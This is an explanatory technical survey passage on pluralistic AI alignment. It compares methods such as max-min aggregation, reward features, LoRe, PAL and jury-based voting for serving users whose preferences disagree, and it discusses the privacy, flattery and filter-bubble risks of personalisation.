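Some minorities want things a model shouldn't provide. If 1% of users wanted abusive answers and had the same utilities as the minority in the example, max-min would still give such answers 25% of the time. Proportional shares would produce 10,000 abusive answers in every million responses.

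Halpern and colleagues propose removing reward models that disagree with people much more often than the best available one does. But this can also remove a harmless minority's view. If the same 20% of people are outvoted on every question, the majority's reward model disagrees with a random person 20% of the time and the minority's 80% of the time. A rule that removes any model with more than three times the lowest disagreement rate would delete the minority's. Votes measure how unusual a preference is, not whether it is harmful, so a developer has to exclude harmful answers by some other standard first. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

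### The cost to average utility

How much protecting the minority lowers average utility depends heavily on the minority's size. The table gives average utility in the example and in a version where the minority is 1% but has the same utilities as before.

| Method | 20% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise average utility | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Max-min | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Proportional shares, or a random ensemble member | 0.76 | 0.98 |
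| Different answers for each group | 1.40 | 1.02 |

Max-min lowers average utility only slightly when the minority is fairly large, but by almost a quarter when it is tiny. Proportional shares lower it less in both cases, though each minority user gets very little when the group is small. These figures assume that every answer pleases only one group. If a developer can find an answer that both groups like, as with the short, positive film reviews, max-min may leave the majority almost as well off. Otherwise, a single policy can give the minority more B answers only by giving the majority fewer of the A answers it prefers. A policy that distinguishes between users avoids this trade-off, but only for groups that the developer can recognise.

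## Reward models for individual users

A developer who keeps each person's votes apart can fit a reward to that person alone, without sorting people into groups. How much this helps depends on why votes split. If 60% of votes favour answer A over answer B, a shared model does best by always giving A, which matches users' choices 60% of the time. Knowing who is asking improves on this only if some users lean towards B. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare the best match without and with this knowledge:

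- without: max(average of p, 1 − average of p)
- with: average of max(p, 1 − p)

If 60% of users always choose A and 40% always choose B, replacing a shared reward model with an accurate one for each user raises the share of choices predicted correctly from 60% to 100%. The share stays at 60% if every user has a 60% chance of choosing A, or if 20% always choose A and the rest choose A or B with equal probability.

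Training a complete reward model for each person takes more votes than most people will ever cast. Most methods therefore share nearly all of the model between users and learn only a few numbers about each user.

### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto and colleagues write user h's reward as a weighted sum:

r_h(x, y) = w₁ × φ₁(x, y) + w₂ × φ₂(x, y) + … + w_d × φ_d(x, y)

The functions φ₁ to φ_d are reward features, which score each response the same way for everyone. The weights w₁ to w_d are specific to user h. Training fits the features and the raters' weights together, using votes labeled with a code for the rater who cast them. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights by logistic regression, a standard method that works with little data.

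Suppose the features are brevity and detail, and a new user compares eight pairs of answers. Four pairs differ only by one unit of brevity, and the user picks the briefer answer in three of them. The other four differ only by one unit of detail, and the user picks the more detailed answer in three of them. Each weight is then log(3/1), or 1.10.

The model can now predict how the user will choose between brevity and detail, even though the user has never made that choice. If answer A is two units briefer than answer B but one unit less detailed, A's reward is higher by 2 × 1.10 − 1.10 = 1.10, so the model predicts the user will choose A 75% of the time. For another user who likes detail just as much but picked the longer answer three times out of four, the weight on brevity is −1.10, and the predicted chance of choosing A is 4%.

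With only eight votes, though, chance can greatly affect the result. If the first user had picked the briefer answer twice instead of three times, the weight on brevity would be zero and the prediction for A would fall from 75% to 25%.

Learned features aren't labeled with names like "brevity". A model could use the sum of brevity and detail as one feature and their difference as another, and with suitable weights it would give each user the same rewards as a model that used brevity and detail as its features.

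Barreto and colleagues also show why it helps to recruit many raters. Suppose m raters cast n votes each, and a developer uses the model's average loss on those votes to estimate its loss on the whole population. The variance of this estimate is

(variation within raters / n + variation between raters) / m

If both kinds of variation equal 1, 1,000 votes from 10 raters give a variance of 0.101, while 1,000 votes from 100 raters give 0.011. More votes from the same 10 people cannot bring it below 0.1. Under the formula, the variance of 1,000 votes is lowest when each comes from a different person, but in practice each rater has to cast several votes so that the model can learn that rater's weights.

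The test used simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten votes from each new user, the model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. Two large language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given the same ten votes in their prompts. That result may not hold for newer models. The simulated users may also differ from real people, few of whom choose a response for its number of adverbs.

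### Other ways to describe a user

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) independently proposed the same weighted sum, under the name low-rank reward modelling. Its weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so representing a user who dislikes brevity requires a separate feature that rewards length.

This constraint has a practical advantage. A developer can train one policy per feature and blend them for each user, without training a policy for every person. By the formula for the best policy, the blend is

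π_h(y | x) is proportional to π₁(y | x)^w₁ × … × π_d(y | x)^w_d

where π₁ to π_d are the policies trained on single features. The formula is exact for whole responses, but a model that writes one word at a time can only approximate it. A simpler option is to generate several responses and give the user the one with the highest personal reward. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 responses per prompt, and the simulated users preferred the personal choice to the shared model's more often as the number of responses grew.

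*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. In one version, each user has an ideal point and prefers responses closer to it. Suppose one prototype's ideal answer has 100 words and another's has 500. A user who is one quarter the first and three quarters the second has an ideal of 400 words. The method can't represent a user who wants 600 words, because 600 is outside the range of the prototypes.

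Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the model, that the number of votes needed from each user grows roughly in proportion to the number of prototypes, once enough other people have voted. In a test on Reddit summaries with simulated users who voted by length alone, the model predicted 92% of new users' choices after ten votes each, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. On real choices between generated images, a single prototype was enough to beat earlier models. The researchers suspect that strict instructions to annotators removed much of the disagreement from such datasets.

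*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds features without knowing who cast which vote. For each vote, the method subtracts the model's internal description of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a feature. A new user's weight on a feature is proportional to exp(−loss), where the loss measures how badly that feature alone predicts the user's votes.

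With five votes and 100 features, a small model's accuracy on a test of personal preferences rose from 71% to 90%. However, 100 random directions reached 85%, so most of the gain came from having many features to choose from. The "users" in this test were categories such as humour and scientific rigour, not people. Barreto and colleagues found no gain from using ten votes to adapt the final layer of an ordinary pooled reward model. It therefore remains doubtful whether anonymous votes can supply the features on which real people's preferences differ.

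An older method, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), trains a neural network called an encoder to turn a few of a user's votes into a probability distribution over a hidden vector z. The reward model then takes z and the response as input. Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty that grows as the distribution of z moves away from a standard one. The model needs no further fitting for a new user, because the encoder can compute the distribution of z from that user's votes.

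In 2024, this method predicted 74.8% of choices for two simulated types of user, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. A newer method, reward features, showed no clear advantage in a close copy of the four-type test, where it scored 61.6%.

Poddar and colleagues also found that different values of z produced rewards on very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for everyone. They therefore replaced each reward with the response's Borda score for the individual user, which is its average predicted chance of beating other responses for that user.

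| Method | What it learns about a new user | Votes per new user in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward features | A weight for each feature | 10–50 |
| LoRe | Weights that add up to 1 | About 4 to 50 |
| PAL | A mixture of prototypes | 10–20 |
| Principal components | A weight for each direction | 5–15 |
| Variational preference learning | A distribution over a hidden vector | 2–8 |

### Tests on real people

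Bose and colleagues compared three of these methods with a pooled model on new users. The first three rows below use data from real people, and the last two use simulated users with very different or fairly similar tastes. The two Reddit rows differ in how many votes from each existing rater went into training.

| Dataset | Votes per new user | Pooled | Variational | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
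| PRISM, 643 new users | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 new raters (100 votes per existing rater) | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 new raters (150 votes per existing rater) | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Simulated, very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Simulated, similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

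For real new users, variational preference learning and PAL beat the pooled model only on Reddit summaries, and only with less training data. With 150 votes from each existing rater, the pooled model beat them both. LoRe gained 10 points on PRISM from about four votes per person, but only 6.2 and 2.4 points on Reddit summaries from 50 votes each. A gain that large from four votes is surprising, especially as some PRISM participants scored nearly identical answers very differently. But LoRe's accuracy rose steadily as new users supplied more votes, which suggests that the votes contributed. Giving new users the average of everyone's weights would show how much of the 10 points came from their own votes.

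The type of disagreement in the data explains much of the variation between studies. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS contains simulated users with deliberately opposite tastes, Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models in place of people, and the third dataset contains five real annotators' votes on Reddit summaries.

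| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Share of each user's choices that match the majority's | Benefit of personal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 51–59% | Largest |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 33–93% | Substantial |
| Reddit summaries | 49% | 81–87% | Small |

On P-SOUPS, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods. On Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, because the majority's choice matched each annotator's more than 80% of the time. Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline when users had cast many votes. The best method, which combined a personal description of each user with training on everyone's votes, beat that baseline by up to 6%.

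One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences well, but the pooled model did not. The method with the best average accuracy captured them only partly, so a developer who chose a method by average accuracy alone would serve this user worse than with a separate model.

New users were harder to serve. Giving them the model of the most similar existing user barely improved on pooling. Group preference optimisation, which trains a small network on many users to predict someone's choices from a few examples, did much better. With 30 to 300 votes from each new user, it came close to separate models trained on about 100,000 votes each. These users were again simulated.

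Personal training can also make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues started from a reward model that could already recognise safe and well-reasoned answers, then trained it further on individual users' votes. Its accuracy on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% with the two simulated datasets, but barely changed with the Reddit summaries. Part of the loss may come from further training on unusual data, which could also make a pooled model less accurate. Methods that freeze the features and learn only weights should lose less of this ability, but a user's votes could still produce a negative weight on a feature that reflects safety.

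### When one answer must serve many people

Personal reward models solve the problem of disagreement only when each person can get a different answer. That isn't possible when a forum sets its moderation rules or a committee publishes a joint statement. Even a personalised chatbot needs a default for people who haven't voted yet, and Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the known users' weights.

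Averaging personal rewards raises the old problem of comparing how strongly different people feel. LoRe requires each person's weights to add up to 1, but this doesn't show that everyone cares equally. A developer can avoid the comparison by using each person's model only to rank the answers. Full rankings also allow voting rules that can't be applied to pooled win rates, including rules based on people's first choices.

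Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built an early system that predicts individual judgements and then combines them openly. Small groups of people in the UK wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that might win the group's agreement. A reward model then read each person's opinion and predicted how strongly that person would agree with each draft. Finally, the system combined the predictions with a formula from welfare economics:

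W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where u is one person's predicted agreement and α sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied. With α = 0, W is the average. As α approaches 1, W approaches the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest value in the group, so that choosing the statement with the highest W becomes the max-min rule.

In the 2022 tests, participants preferred the chosen statements to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. When a group started out divided, everyone agreed with a statement in 41% of rounds. The statements also depended on whose opinions the model had read. When the researchers secretly withheld some opinions from the model, the people who wrote them rated the statement about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

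The choice between the average, the geometric mean and the minimum made no measurable difference to people's ratings. One likely reason is that the drafts were all attempts at compromise, so the same draft often scored well on all three measures.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a newer system, which suggests that the voting rule matters more when people and answers differ more. The system uses personal reward models as a jury. Each juror's model ranks the candidate answers, and a published voting rule picks the winner. The main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each juror's next remaining choice. Exact copies of an answer don't change the result, which is useful when a language model writes several versions of the same answer.

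Freedman tested this on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who gave different weights to six moral concerns such as equality and respect for authority. With twenty comparisons per juror, the models ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs correctly. Four voting rules chose the same answer in seven out of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one question out of three when the juries were mixed. On gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the Borda and Copeland rules most often chose the 20th-century jury's.

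The developer can update the jury by recruiting new jurors and fitting only their weights. Keeping older jurors makes the jury larger but less current. If people's values shift by at most δ per period, a jury drawn equally from the last five periods lags behind the population by at most 2δ on average.

Open voting lets outsiders check how the rankings produced the result, but the rankings are still predictions. Freedman's simulated jurors followed the model's assumptions exactly, and the developer knew the six relevant features in advance. LoRe mispredicted 29% of real people's choices on PRISM, and errors at that rate could easily change a close vote. A developer could reduce the risk by asking the real jurors to vote whenever the predicted result is close.

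### Privacy, flattery and isolation

Personal reward models need each person's votes to be linked together, and linked votes can be revealing even without a name. Barreto and colleagues point out that a user's weights could be learned locally while a central system trains the shared features. The votes could then stay on the user's device. But if the chatbot runs on the company's servers, the company still needs the weights to personalise its answers. The weights contain less information than a full history of votes, though a weight on a politically charged feature could reveal someone's views.

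A personal model could also learn to flatter. Suppose 30% of users choose a flattering answer over a plain one three times out of four, and the other 70% choose it one time in four. Flattering answers get 40% of the pooled votes, so a shared reward model discourages flattery for everyone. Personal models would discourage it for most people but give it a weight of 1.10 for the 30% who like it, who may be the people it harms most.

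A reward model could personalise only some features. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features for qualities that people broadly agree on, such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could fix the weights on these for everyone and let each user's votes set only the weights on matters of taste, such as length and tone. The developer would need a reliable way to measure each quality with a fixed weight, and some qualities can be hard to tell apart, such as flattery and warmth. The developer would also sometimes overrule users' votes.

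Dong and colleagues warn that personalised models could create filter bubbles, reinforce existing biases and deepen political divisions. Fixed weights on accuracy would limit how much the facts could vary between users, but two accurate answers can still emphasise different things. For political questions, a developer could switch personalisation off or use a system like Bakker and colleagues' to look for a statement that people with opposing views accept. Bakker and colleagues caution that others could present such a statement as unanimous when some people disagree, so anyone who publishes one should report how many people rejected it.
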